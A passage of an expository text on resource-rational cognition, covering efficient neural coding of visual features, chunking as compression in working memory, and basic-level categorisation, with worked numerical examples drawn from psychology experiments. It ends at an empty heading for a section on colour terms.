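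Edges describe photographs well because photographs contain many of them, so much of this solution comes from the structure of the world. The sparsity penalty is the reason the code uses only a few edges at a time. It limits activity rather than the number of cells, and a sparse code may even have more cells than the image has pixels. The success of sparse coding therefore does not show that the brain is short of neurons, although impulses may use a lot of energy.

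### Finer discrimination for common values

The cumulative curve also predicts what an animal should be able to tell apart. Fisher information, J, measures how precisely a noisy response indicates the value that caused it. For the neuron in the derivation, with noise of standard deviation σ, √J is the slope of the response curve divided by σ. Since the slope is proportional to p(c),

√J(c) ∝ p(c)

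The smallest difference that the neuron can reliably signal is proportional to 1/√J. The total of √J over all contrasts cannot exceed r_max/σ, so a neuron that already uses its full range can become more precise about some contrasts only by becoming less precise about others. When √J is proportional to how common each value is, people should detect smaller differences between common values. For example, if horizontal edges are twice as common as diagonal ones, and people can just detect a tilt of 2 degrees from the diagonal, they should detect a tilt of 1 degree from the horizontal. Deep Ganguli and Eero Simoncelli extended the analysis to populations of neurons in 2014, and in 2015 Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker used a similar rule to predict systematic errors in perception.

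The rule also depends on the goal. If the goal is to minimise the average squared error in judging c, the best slope is proportional to the cube root of p(c). A value eight times as common then gets twice the precision, whereas maximising information would give it eight times the precision. Both goals favour common values, so a rough match between frequency and precision isn't enough to tell which goal, if either, the visual system serves.

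Orientation is the best-studied case. People detect small changes in tilt most easily near horizontal and vertical, which are also the most common edge orientations in photographs. Ahna Girshick and colleagues asked people to compare orientations and found that their judgements leaned towards horizontal and vertical when the stimuli were uncertain. As *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* recounts, the expectations the researchers inferred from these judgements matched the distribution of orientations they measured in photographs. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* reports a similar pattern in people's judgements and in activity in the early visual cortex.

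Raising animals in unusual surroundings tests the environment's role in this tuning. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* describes classic experiments on kittens that saw only horizontal or only vertical lines. The kittens behaved as if blind to the missing orientation, and their neurons responded disproportionately to the one they had seen. The bias lasted after years of normal vision. The kittens' surroundings clearly shaped their neural code, but the experiments don't show whether an animal with more neurons would have developed the same bias.

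### Common signals and useful signals

Frequency is a poor guide to importance when a rare signal matters a great deal. Frogs snap at small moving objects and often flee from large ones, especially those high in the visual field. Some cells in the frog's eye respond strongly to the kind of stimulus that triggers hunting. Barlow called such stimuli "passwords" and proposed that detecting them might be another function of sensory relays. Such a detector does not distinguish among most other stimuli because the frog has no use for the differences.

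Atick suggests that detectors like these suit animals with very specific needs. An animal that must adapt to new situations does better with a code that keeps most of the information, since it can't know in advance which details will matter. It is therefore reasonable to assume that early vision in flexible animals codes signals efficiently without being tuned to a particular task. This assumption is less reasonable for stages of processing closer to action.

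### Learning without a capacity limit

Artificial neural networks can show a match between sensitivity and frequency without any obvious shortage of resources, even though such a match seems to imply scarcity. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, tested three networks trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured how much each layer's activity changed when a striped pattern turned slightly. All three were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical. Yet they had no noise during testing, had internal layers larger than the input image, and belonged to a class of systems that can memorise millions of random examples.

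The networks acquired this pattern largely from their training images. Untrained networks lacked it, and retraining on photographs rotated by 45 degrees increased sensitivity to diagonals. Some extra sensitivity to horizontal and vertical remained, which Benjamin and colleagues traced to the networks' architecture, including the rectangular grid on which some of them pool information. In a cleaner test, the researchers shifted every hue in the training images by 90 degrees, and the network's peaks of sensitivity to hue shifted too.

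They attribute the effect to gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly changes a network's connections in whatever direction most reduces its errors. To study this, they trained a simple network to reproduce small patches of photographs, giving it enough connections to do so perfectly. Each patch is a mixture of independent patterns, and the more a pattern varied across the photographs, the faster the network learned it. Suppose the network's remaining error on each pattern shrinks at a constant percentage rate, and that this rate is four times as high for one pattern as for another. When the network has learned 98 per cent of the faster pattern, it has learned only 63 per cent of the slower one. With unlimited training it would learn both completely, but training always stops before then.

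A feature's usefulness for the task also affects how well a network learns it. In another experiment, Benjamin and colleagues trained a network to name the orientation of stripes, with some orientations more common than others. They added errors to the labels of the common orientations so that the training data contained the same total information about each orientation. The network still became more sensitive to the common ones. But a feature that carried no information about the labels remained unlearned, however common it was.

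These results weaken the inference from an efficient code to a shortage of neurons. They don't show that human vision works this way, and Benjamin and colleagues accept that noise and energy also constrain the brain. Child development offers some support, however. The finest stripes that children can see become finer roughly in line with age, as they did with training in the simple network. Children who gain sight through cataract surgery also improve gradually. Limited experience still constrains the learner, and a resource-rational model could include that constraint, but more neurons would not remove it.

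The two explanations predict different effects of extra practice with diagonals. If people's sensitivity to diagonals is low because they have had too little experience with them, practice should improve it without worsening judgements of other orientations. But if the visual system has already used up a fixed capacity, the improvement should make horizontal and vertical judgements worse.

Rapid adaptation seems closer to the second pattern. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) emphasises that efficient coding requires sensory systems to follow the current distribution of stimuli. Motion-sensitive neurons in the fly are exposed to speeds of around 50 degrees per second in straight flight and 2,000 in acrobatics, and they rescale their responses to the current range in the way that transmits the most information. A neuron with an unlimited, noiseless response range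 could represent slow and fast motion equally well without rescaling. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that adaptation might itself be a fast form of learning, but a bounded response range would still explain why the neuron has to keep changing its code.

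## How chunking compresses what is held in memory

People can save memory capacity by storing a list in a shorter form. Someone who hears the letters B, B, C, F, B, I can store them as two chunks, the familiar names BBC and FBI, instead of as six separate letters.

### Seven items or four chunks

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, compared two limits that both seemed to be near seven. People asked to identify single tones can distinguish only about six pitches without mistakes, however many tones the experimenter uses. Across the stimuli that Miller surveyed, from loudness to the saltiness of water, such judgements conveyed 2.6 bits of information on average. Memory span, the longest list that people can repeat back after one presentation, is about seven items for digits.

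Miller concluded that memory span is limited by the number of chunks, almost regardless of how many bits each chunk contains. He had at first expected the limit to be a fixed number of bits. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so a span of seven digits holds about 23 bits. A random word from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so under a 23-bit limit people should manage only two or three words. They repeat about five, or 50 bits, but only about nine binary digits (0s and 1s), or 9 bits.

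George Miller admitted that he could not define a chunk precisely. Five short words are also about 15 speech sounds, and we treat the word as the unit mainly by intuition. This risks circularity. If a chunk is defined as whatever people can remember about seven of, the claim that they remember about seven chunks is true by definition.

Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, treats seven as a rough estimate and argues for a limit of three to five chunks. In an ordinary span test, people can group the digits as they arrive and repeat them silently, which raises the number they can recall. The lower limit applies to what people can keep in the focus of attention without these strategies. Cowan suggests that other temporary stores may lose their contents with time instead of having a fixed size.

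### Rewriting a list

Miller describes an experiment in which Sidney Smith taught 20 people to rename groups of binary digits. When the groups have three digits, 101 becomes 5 and 000 becomes 0, so 18 binary digits become six ordinary digits. After studying the codes for a few minutes, people could remember more binary digits, but the improvement was smaller than Smith expected, so he practiced the codes himself. He could remember 12 digits from 0 to 7, and by recoding in threes he could repeat 36 binary digits. With larger groups he reached about 40.

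Smith's code shortens the list without reducing its information. Thirty-six random binary digits carry 36 bits, and so do the 12 digits that stand for them. A code can save bits only if the list has some regularity, as this string of 12 digits does:

4 4 4 4 2 3 4 5 8 7 6 5

Each run of four digits follows a rule, so a person can replace it with a first digit, a direction and a length. The three runs become "4 same 4, 2 up 4, 8 down 4", which takes nine symbols. Because every run has the same length, this can be shortened to "fours: 4 same, 2 up, 8 down", which takes seven. Someone who stores each run as a unit has three chunks to remember.

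Twelve random digits carry about 40 bits. In the nine-symbol version, each run takes 3.3 bits for the first digit, 1.6 for one of three directions and 3 for a length from one to eight. The three runs total about 24 bits, roughly the same as seven random digits. This code would expand a 12-digit string with no runs to 36 symbols, because each digit would need its own direction and length.

Mathy and Feldman (2012), in *What's magic about magic numbers?*, define a chunk as a unit in the most compressed code for a list. They base this on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. This is a kind of description length, the length of the shortest description of something in a given language. Researchers also use description length to predict how hard logical concepts are to learn. Mathy and Feldman's definition avoids the circularity because an experimenter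 can count the chunks in a list before anyone tries to remember it, though the count depends on which rules the code allows.

To test the definition, Mathy and Feldman gave people lists of digits with rising and falling runs of different lengths. People's span depended on the number of runs in a list, with a limit of about three or four runs. Mathy and Feldman argue that this limit is equivalent to about seven digits in a typical list, which usually contains some pattern people can use. On this account, Miller's seven is the number of items before compression, and Cowan's four is the number of chunks after it.

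People can find such patterns without training. Chekaf, Cowan and Mathy (2016), in *Chunk Formation in Immediate Memory and How It Relates to Data Compression*, asked people to recall new sequences immediately. People recalled about three items when a sequence had no structure, and this number increased linearly with the amount of structure. Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, measured structure with a language in which one repeat can contain another, so that AABBAABB becomes "two As then two Bs, twice". The length of the shortest description in this language fitted people's memory better than six earlier models did.

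### What experts remember

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds each. When the positions came from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master put back about 16 pieces correctly from memory, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon placed the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three remembered only a few.

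Chase and Simon also had the players copy a position that they could look back at. Players usually put down the pieces from a single glance less than two seconds apart, and these pieces tended to attack or defend one another or stand close together. The researchers then treated pauses of more than two seconds in the memory task as boundaries between chunks, and found that the master's chunks were larger. The study had only three players, so it is weak evidence about individuals. When Fernand Gobet and Simon later pooled 13 studies, they found that stronger players do remember random positions slightly better. Even a random board can contain a few familiar patterns by chance.

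Practice with digits can have a similarly narrow effect. Chase and K. Anders Ericsson trained a student known as SF, a keen runner, until he could repeat 79 digits by recoding them as running times and dates. When they gave him letters instead, his span was about six. SF had learned many chunks for digits, but the training had not enlarged his working memory in general.

### Shorter codes for colours

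Timothy Brady, Talia Konkle and George Alvarez tested in 2009 whether people use regularities among colours to remember more of them. As Norris, Kalm and Hall (2019) recount in *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, participants saw four circles, each with two coloured rings, for one second and then had to recall the colour of one ring. Every colour was equally common overall, but some pairs often appeared together. The estimated number of colours that people remembered rose over the session. Their estimated capacity in bits, based on a code that gives common pairs shorter descriptions, stayed constant.

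A simplified example shows how a person can remember more colours with the same memory capacity. Suppose there are 64 equally common pairs of colours, so each pair takes 6 bits, and a person can hold 14 bits. The person can then remember two of the four pairs in a display. Now suppose that four of the 64 pairs become much more common, each making up an eighth of all the pairs people see. An efficient code uses 3 bits for each of these and about 7 for each of the others. A display of all four common pairs takes 12 bits, so the person can remember all eight colours.

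This code keeps every colour exactly, but a 2018 model by Matthew Nassar, Julie Helmers and Michael Frank treats chunking as lossy compression, in which the shorter code loses some detail. For example, a person who can store only two values might have to remember three colours, at 20, 40 and 200 degrees on a 360-degree colour wheel. They could store 30 for the first two and 200 for the third, with an average error of about 7 degrees. Storing two colours exactly and guessing the third would give an average error of 30 degrees, because a random guess is off by 90 degrees on average. If the colours were evenly spaced, at 20, 140 and 260 degrees, guessing would be better, because merging two of them would give an average error of 40 degrees.

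Storing one value for two similar colours is an abstraction because it drops the difference between them, but Smith's recoding of binary digits is not an abstraction, since anyone who knows the code can recover each digit. Nassar and his colleagues found, as their model predicts, that chunking helped people remember more colours but made their memory of each less precise. According to the models, apparent differences in capacity between people were due to differences in how they chunked.

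More recent work suggests that lossy chunking is common. Chunharas and Brady (2026), in *Chunking, Attraction, Repulsion, and Ensemble Effects Are Ubiquitous in Visual Working Memory*, reanalysed 137,986 trials from 11 datasets and concluded that people always compress a display, using its overall gist and clusters of items. Harasimczuk, O'Donnell and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptual and perceptual chunking of real-world objects in visual working memory*, tested memory for pairs of everyday objects. People remembered related pairs better than unrelated ones, mostly because they retained the gist and coarse visual detail. This advantage did not extend to fine detail when the test included new objects that resembled the old ones.

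### Compression or reconstruction

Familiar chunks might also be easier to recall because people can use long-term knowledge to reconstruct a damaged memory trace, a process psychologists call redintegration. The trace itself takes up as much room in short-term memory as it would for unfamiliar material. Suppose someone hears "lisp", and what remains in short-term memory an instant later fits "lisp" slightly better than "list", by 60 to 40. If "list" is nine times as common, Bayes' theorem gives it a probability of 86 per cent. Reconstruction can therefore introduce errors, and people do sometimes recall a rare word as a common one that sounds similar.

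The two accounts make different predictions about the items outside a chunk. Kowialiewski and colleagues (2022) give the letter lists PDFVDHT and LKMVDHT as an example. Both end in VDHT, but only the first begins with a familiar chunk, PDF. If people compress PDF into one unit, they have more room in memory for the other letters and should recall VDHT better in the first list than in the second. If they only use their knowledge of "PDF" to repair a faded memory of those three letters, they should recall VDHT no better in the first list.

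Brady and his colleagues found that people remembered uncommon colour pairs better when the display also contained common ones, as compression predicts. *How does chunking help working memory?* (Thalmann, Souza and Oberauer, 2019) reports four experiments in which chunks also helped people recall unchunked material. But participants had to recall one group of items at a time, and Norris and colleagues suspected that this had encouraged chunking, so they ran six experiments, each with 28 participants, using more standard tasks. The lists had six or seven words and included different numbers of familiar pairs, such as "oil can", or familiar triples.

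| Familiar chunks | Task | Memory for the other words |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Recognition (two experiments) | No better with more pairs |
| Pairs | Recall in order | Better, but mostly at one position |
| Triples | Recognition | Better only with two triples in the list |
| Triples | Recall in order (two experiments) | Better, mainly after a triple |

In the first recognition experiment, people recognised about 80 per cent of the words in pairs and 73 per cent of the single words, however many pairs the list contained. Reconstruction predicts this result. If people had stored each pair as one unit, a list with three pairs would have shrunk from seven units to four, which should have left plenty of room in memory for the remaining word. Extra training on the pairs did not change the pattern. The improvement when people recalled the words in order is hard to interpret, because knowing where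 the pairs were also narrows down where a single word could have been.

The triples are better evidence for compression, but they mainly helped memory for later words, whereas spare capacity should help the whole list. Norris and colleagues explain this with a model in which people store words one after another and each word makes the next a little weaker. If a triple counts as one word, the word after it is effectively second in the list instead of fourth. The model fits the results well, but in one experiment it fits equally well if a triple weakens later words up to one and a half times as much as a single word does. A triple therefore seems to take up less memory than three words, but possibly more than one.

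Norris and colleagues suggest that pairs and triples differ because chunking takes effort. A person has to recognise the chunk, recode it and unpack it at recall, and a pair may save too little memory to justify that effort. The researchers did not vary the effort themselves, but earlier experiments support the idea. In one they cite, people trained for 28 sessions to recode groups of four binary digits. Training gave them an advantage of about 50 per cent when the digits arrived slowly, but only 12 per cent when they arrived four times as fast.

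Unpacking a chunk also takes time. Huang and Awh (2018), in *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels*, propose that people store only a label for a familiar pair and retrieve its contents when they need them. In their experiments, familiar pairs of colours or letters improved memory, but not when people had to answer quickly. Their proposal combines compression and reconstruction, since the label may take less room than the pair while the details come from long-term memory. The verbal experiments also suggest that people use both, so better memory for a familiar chunk does not by itself show that the chunk has freed any capacity.

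### Learning which items to join

People in these experiments mostly knew the chunks already or learned them beforehand. In *Chunking as a rational solution to the speed–accuracy trade-off*, Wu, Éltető and colleagues (2023) studied how people form chunks while pressing keys. A cue on a screen showed which of four keys to press next. In one sequence, key B followed A 90 per cent of the time and D followed C equally often, while C followed B and A followed D 70 per cent of the time. Someone who expects B after A can press it sooner, but may press it by mistake when the cue shows another key.

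Their model starts with the four single keys as its chunks, and then repeats three steps:

1. It divides the sequence into its current chunks and counts how often each chunk cᵢ occurs and how often each chunk cⱼ comes next.
2. It picks the pair with the highest joint probability, P(cᵢ) P(cⱼ|cᵢ), as a candidate for merging.
3. It keeps the merged chunk if this reduces a loss that combines average reaction time, RT, with the error rate, Err:

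L = w RT + (1 − w) Err

The weight w runs from 0, when only accuracy matters, to 1, when only speed does. If the four keys are equally common, A and B have a joint probability of 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, compared with 0.175 for B and C, so the model tests joining A and B first. Suppose that a merger saves 0.2 seconds on the second key and that every exception causes an error. Joining A and B then reduces the loss if 0.2w is greater than 0.1(1 − w), that is, when w is above one-third. Joining B and C produces three times as many errors, so it reduces the loss only when w is above 0.6. In the full model, an exception does not always cause an error, because the expected key only gets a head start over the one on the screen.

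The model learns the true probabilities when only accuracy matters, but treats the 90 and 70 per cent transitions as certain when only speed matters. A chunk formed this way is an abstraction because it ignores the exceptions.

Wu and colleagues tested the model in two experiments. When a person pressed a key unusually fast, the researchers took this as a sign that the key press fell within a chunk. In the first experiment, 122 people practised sequences that had no fixed chunks, the fixed chunk AB or the fixed chunk ABC. When everyone was then tested on the same sequence, people mostly used the chunks from their own training. The expected effect was missing on one measure, as practice with ABC did not make people's reaction times for B and C more alike. In the second experiment, 90 people practised the sequence with the 90 and 70 per cent transitions. Half were told to be fast and half to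 be accurate, with bonuses to match. In a later test with the same instructions for everyone, the group that had practised for speed showed a larger increase in chunks of two and three keys.

The sequence had the same structure for both groups, so its structure can't explain the difference between them. However, the researchers changed people's goals and did not vary their capacity. They also compared their model with few alternatives, so the results support a trade-off more strongly than they support this particular algorithm.

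The same group later studied chunks made of other chunks. *Learning Patterns and Abstractions from Perceptual Sequences* (Wu, Éltető and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that first finds the smallest units in a sequence and then combines them. It might join T and H, for example, and later join TH and E. People seem to reuse chunks in a similar way, and in the key-pressing experiments they did so more often when the sequences they practised contained real chunks or when they were working for speed. In another 2025 model, Wu and other colleagues added variables, which are slots that several chunks can fill. A learner who knows "good morning" and "good evening" could then store "good" followed by a time of day.

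### Regularities and limits

Chunks mostly follow regularities in people's experience. Brady and colleagues made particular colours easier to remember together by showing them together more often, and Wu and colleagues did the same with keys. Chess masters' chunks suit real games because masters have studied positions from those games. A capacity limit alone would not determine which pieces or colours people group together.

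People need chunks because their working memory is limited. Someone with unlimited working memory could store 40 binary digits as they came, without the work of recoding them. Chunking also reduces flexibility. Ertas and Gunseli (2026), in *Buy One, Get the Rest Free*, taught people chunks of three colours and found that accessing one colour activated the whole chunk, even when this hurt performance.

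Tighter cognitive limits do not always lead to more chunking. A small memory makes chunks more useful, but a shortage of time can make them harder to form or unpack. Limits other than memory can also make chunks worthwhile. In the key-pressing task, the cue showed people which key to press, so they had no list to remember, but they still formed chunks because expecting the next key saved time.

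## Why people name things at a middle level of generality

Someone who sees a collie in the street could call it an animal, a dog or a collie, but will probably call it a dog. People usually name things first at this middle level, which psychologists call the basic level. Like chunks, categories follow regularities in people's experience, and "dog" groups animals that share many features. But the same animals also belong to broader and narrower categories, so the regularities alone do not explain why people prefer "dog".

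### Bundles of features

One of the two principles that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch offers in *Principles of Categorization* (1978) is that features, as people perceive them, come in correlated bundles. In an example from Tversky and Hemenway's *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, an animal with a beak probably also has wings, flies and builds nests. If every combination of features were equally common, people could infer nothing else about an animal from its beak, and no way of grouping animals would be better than another.

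Rosch's other principle is that categories should give "maximum information with the least cognitive effort". These aims conflict, because knowing that an animal is a collie allows more predictions than knowing that it is a dog, but telling collies from other breeds takes more effort. Her account therefore explains categories partly by which features occur together in the world and partly by the limits of the mind. She meant the principles to explain the categories found in a culture, not as a model of how a person recognises an object or how a child learns words.

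### Finding the basic level

In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) looked for the basic level in nine hierarchies. In one task, 200 students read names of objects and had 90 seconds to list the attributes of each. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists. The table gives the average number of shared attributes per category at each level, after correction.

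| Hierarchy | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture, chair, kitchen chair | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Tool, hammer, claw hammer | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Tree, oak, white oak | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Bird, sparrow, song sparrow | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

The lists contained no attributes for furniture in general, but an average of seven for chairs, tables and lamps. More specific categories, such as kitchen chairs and floor lamps, averaged less than one more. The researchers had expected "oak" and "sparrow" to be at the basic level, like "chair", but most of the attributes listed for them also applied to trees or birds in general, so the basic level for these students was "tree" and "bird".

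Attribute lists depend on what people can put into words, so the researchers also compared shapes. They traced outlines from photographs, adjusted them to the same size and orientation, and laid one over another. They then divided the area that two outlines shared by the area that only one of them covered. For example, if two outlines of 10 square centimetres share 8, each has 2 left over, so the ratio is 8/4, or 2. In 15 of 16 comparisons, objects from the same middle category, such as two cars, overlapped more than objects from the same broad category, such as a car and a motorcycle. Objects from the same narrow category overlapped more still, but this further increase was much smaller. This is good evidence that middle categories follow physical similarities, although the researchers started from categories that English already had and chose the usual angle for viewing each object.

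In a verification task, students heard a name, saw a picture half a second later and pressed a key to show whether the two matched. Correct matches took 535 milliseconds for middle-level names, 591 for broad names and 659 for narrow ones. In a naming task, students wrote names for pictures of 54 objects, and 1,595 of their 1,618 answers were at the middle level. They wrote "chair" even when the chair was the only furniture in their set, so "furniture" would have identified it. They also wrote "chair" when the set contained two kinds of chair, which the word could not tell apart. Most students knew the other names, and the broad word was often more common in written English. Since the students barely adjusted their names to the set, they may have been following a habit that works in most situations.

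Young children also find the basic level easy. Rosch and colleagues showed three-year-olds sets of three pictures and asked them to pick the two that were the same kind of thing. The children chose correctly 99 per cent of the time when the answer was two cats or two cars, but only 55 per cent when it was, for example, a cat and a dog. Guessing would have been correct 33 per cent of the time.

### Measuring a category's usefulness

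Rosch and colleagues suggested that basic categories have the highest cue validity, which is how strongly features indicate the category. If this is measured as the probability that something with a feature belongs to the category, it cannot single out basic categories. Anything with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as a bird, so no category can score higher than the broadest one. The reverse probability, that a member of the category has the feature, favours narrow categories, because a robin is more likely to fly than a bird in general.

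Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, propose a measure called category utility. They assume that categories are useful because they help people predict features. Suppose someone must guess whether an unseen object has feature f, and guesses "yes" as often as the feature occurs. This is the probability matching described earlier. The chance that the object has the feature and the person guesses so is then P(f)². If the person learns that the object belongs to category c, the chance becomes P(f|c)². This gain is available only for the share of objects that belong to the category, P(c), so

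CU(c) = P(c) Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]

where the sum runs over all the features. A feature that everything shares adds nothing. All tabloids use black ink, but so do other newspapers, so learning that a newspaper is a tabloid does not improve guesses about its ink.

For example, eight objects might fall into two broad categories, furniture and fruit. These divide into four middle categories (chairs, lamps, apples and peaches), each containing two narrow categories with one object each. Every broad category has one feature of its own, every middle category has three, and every narrow category has one.

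For the category "chair", P(c) is 1/4. All chairs have the furniture feature and the three chair features, so these four features contribute 4 to the sum of P(f|c)². Each of the two narrow features belongs to half the chairs, so they add 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5, for a total of 4.5. Without any category, the sum of P(f)² over all 22 features is 1.375. The utility of "chair" is therefore (4.5 − 1.375)/4 = 0.78.

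| Level | Share of objects in each category | Features guessed correctly | Gain over no category | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1/2 | 2.75 | 1.38 | 0.69 |
| Middle | 1/4 | 4.5 | 3.13 | 0.78 |
| Narrow | 1/8 | 5 | 3.63 | 0.45 |

The middle level has the highest utility. Apples form a good category only because three features go together in them. The factor P(c), the probability that an object belongs to the category, then determines which level is best by penalizing narrow categories. Without it, the narrow level would have the highest utility, because knowing exactly what an object is always allows the best guesses about its features.

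Corter and Gluck derive the penalty on narrow categories from how rarely each one applies, without assuming any mental limit. But someone who always knew an object's narrow category would gain 3.63 correct guesses per object, more than someone who knew only its middle-level category. Preferring the middle level makes sense if each extra category takes effort to learn, store or recognise.

The penalty per bit from the earlier example with four kinds of street can represent this effort. Identifying an object's category takes 1 bit at the broad level, 2 at the middle level and 3 at the narrow level. If each additional correct guess is worth one point, the narrow level is best when the penalty is below 0.5 points per bit. The middle level is best from there to about 1.56 points, and above that no level is worth the effort. The objects and their features stay the same, so in this example a limit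 on the mind determines the best level.

### Testing category utility

Corter and Gluck applied their measure to published attribute lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. It correctly picked all nine basic categories, such as apple and guitar. However, they had analyzed each broad category on its own, so learning that something was a fruit could not improve any guesses about it. When they added an imaginary contrasting category for each, the measure picked only five of the nine. The result therefore depends on which other objects one includes, and it is hard to decide which ones to include for everyday life.

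Laboratory categories avoid this difficulty because the experimenter decides what they contain. In a 1983 experiment, Joachim Hoffmann and Michael Ziessler taught three groups of people different hierarchies of eight drawings. The basic level was the broad one in one hierarchy, the middle one in another and the narrow one in the third, depending on where the shared features were. Category utility was highest at the basic level in two of the hierarchies and tied between the broad and middle levels in the other hierarchy. The names were invented, so familiarity with the words cannot explain the result. But the experiment varied only the features, not people's cognitive capacity, so it doesn't show whether cognitive limits also matter.

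*Categorization*, a conference abstract by Jiao, describes three experiments that used mouse movements to track what information people sampled. People favoured information that applied to a whole category more when they had less time and when the category had more members. Both changes are what we would expect if people used limited attention efficiently, although they spread their attention more evenly than would have been best. The time-pressure result gives some support to the idea that cognitive limits shape what people attend to, but the experiments didn't test which names people prefer.

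### What experts see

One student in the 1976 study, a former aeroplane mechanic, listed many more attributes of aeroplanes than the others did and pictured the planes from below, with their engines in view. Rosch and colleagues suggested that experts might have a different basic level.

Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, studied dog experts and birdwatchers with at least ten years' experience. Each group served as novices for the other's animals, so the study compared the same people, with the same general memory and attention, inside and outside their field. When 24 of these experts listed features, they added about as many new ones for a narrow category in their own field, such as "robin", as for the middle category, "bird". Outside their field, they added far fewer at the narrow level.

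In a naming task, birdwatchers used the narrow name for 74 per cent of the birds, and dog experts used it for 40 per cent of the dogs. For the other group's animals, the figure was only 21 per cent. Birdwatchers have to identify species quickly, whereas dog experts often train or breed just one or two breeds, so people's goals probably explain some of the difference between the groups. The experts' times for confirming that a name matched a picture, in milliseconds, show a similar pattern:

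| Experts and pictures | Narrow name | Middle name | Broad name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdwatchers, birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
| Birdwatchers, dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |

In their own field, experts were about as fast with narrow names as with middle ones. Tanaka and Taylor interpret this to mean that expertise makes the narrow level easier to access without creating a new basic level. Dogs have similar overall shapes however much someone knows about breeds. In their view, the middle level is still the one at which objects look alike, but it loses some of its advantage in naming and recognition.

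The eight objects can show why knowledge would have this effect. Suppose a novice knows one feature specific to each narrow category, while an expert knows three, as many as for each middle category. If each bit of information subtracts one point, the middle level scores higher for the novice, by 1.13 points to 0.63, and the narrow level scores higher for the expert, by 2.38 to 1.88. The best level changes with learning even though the penalty per bit stays the same. Category utility is much less sensitive to expertise, and would be highest for the middle level until the expert knew 22 features specific to each narrow category. This suggests that it penalises narrow categories too severely, at least for experts.

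### Plants and animals across societies

The anthropologist Brent Berlin studied how traditional societies classify plants and animals, and placed the most natural groupings at about the level of the genus, such as oak or maple. He also argued that languages develop names at this level first. Rosch and colleagues, following Berlin, expected "oak" to be basic, but their students in California treated "tree" as basic.

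People who know plants well name them more as Berlin expected. Tanaka and Taylor cite a study by Janet Dougherty in which the Tzeltal, a Maya people, identified common plants and animals at the level of "oak" rather than "tree". Brian Stross found that Tzeltal children learn these more specific plant names before the broader ones. People who farm find these distinctions useful and have plenty of chances to learn them in daily life.

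Rosch and colleagues considered whether "oak" might lack a distinct bundle of features, since oaks and maples overlap in tree shape, leaf shape and type of seed across all North American species. Berlin replied that people who create a folk classification live in one area and meet only a few species of each genus, so they see clearer gaps between genera. English has many one-word names at this level, such as "oak", "trout" and "sparrow", which suggests that its speakers once relied on it too, and that city students have probably lost knowledge their ancestors had.

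The groupings themselves vary less than the preferred level. The biologist Ernst Mayr reported that people in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea had 136 names for what he counted as 137 species of birds. In a 1995 review of cross-cultural research, Barbara Malt found wide agreement between folk and scientific groupings of plants and animals, although the ways people used the plants and animals also had some influence on the folk groupings. Some of this agreement may come from human perception, since scientists have the same senses as everyone else. But the agreement would be hard to explain if each culture drew its boundaries arbitrarily. Agreement may also be especially likely for living things, because species often have gaps between them, whereas colours shade into one another.

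### Does the basic level come first?

Rosch and colleagues concluded from their verification times that people first recognise an object at its basic level. They suggested that people then infer the broad category from that, and look for further details to find the narrow one. Experts are a problem for this account, because a birdwatcher who had to recognise "bird" before "robin" should be slower with "robin". Unusual members of a category are also a problem, because Gregory Murphy and Hiram Brownell found that people confirm that a picture shows a penguin faster than they confirm that it shows a bird. They argue that people are faster with categories that are more informative and differ more from their neighbours, as "penguin" and most basic categories do.

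When people see a picture very briefly, they can recognise its broad category before its middle one, which reverses the usual order. Marc Macé and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who saw photographs for a fraction of a second took 40 to 65 milliseconds longer to decide that an animal was a bird or a dog than to decide that it was an animal. The delay disappeared when none of the other photographs showed a different kind of animal, so the extra time seems to come from telling birds or dogs apart from other animals.

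Timothy Rogers and Karalyn Patterson (2007) found that when people categorised pictures at their own pace, they did best at the basic level ("dog"), as usual, but when they had to respond very fast, they did better at the broader level ("animal"). They explain this with a neural network model in which similar objects produce similar patterns of activity. Early in processing, an unfinished pattern may be enough to indicate "animal" but not "dog". Later, the pattern for "dog" becomes distinct, and its name gains the advantage. People can therefore know something about the broad category before the basic one, even though "dog" is the first name they are ready to say.

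Rogers and Patterson also tested patients whose brain disease had damaged their knowledge of concepts. These patients categorised pictures more accurately at the broad level than at the basic level, which would be surprising if they had to recognise a dog as a dog before they could recognise it as an animal. The rapid-response experiment is closer to a test of limited resources, because people classified the same kinds of picture more coarsely when they had less time. The patients had lost knowledge, so their results resemble the difference between experts and novices more than a change in how much effort thinking takes.

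## How languages divide colour and kinship

Colours blend into one another, without the gaps that often separate species. If unrelated languages still divide colours in similar ways, gaps between colours can't be the main reason. The boundaries could come from human colour vision, from which colours people need to mention, or from the extra effort that more words require.

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that languages add colour words in a fairly fixed order: dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue. *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns* describes the World Color Survey, which Berlin and Kay ran to test their ideas. About 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages named 330 coloured chips, one at a time. The languages compared on these chips, including English, have between 3 and 11 major colour words.

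### Complexity and accuracy

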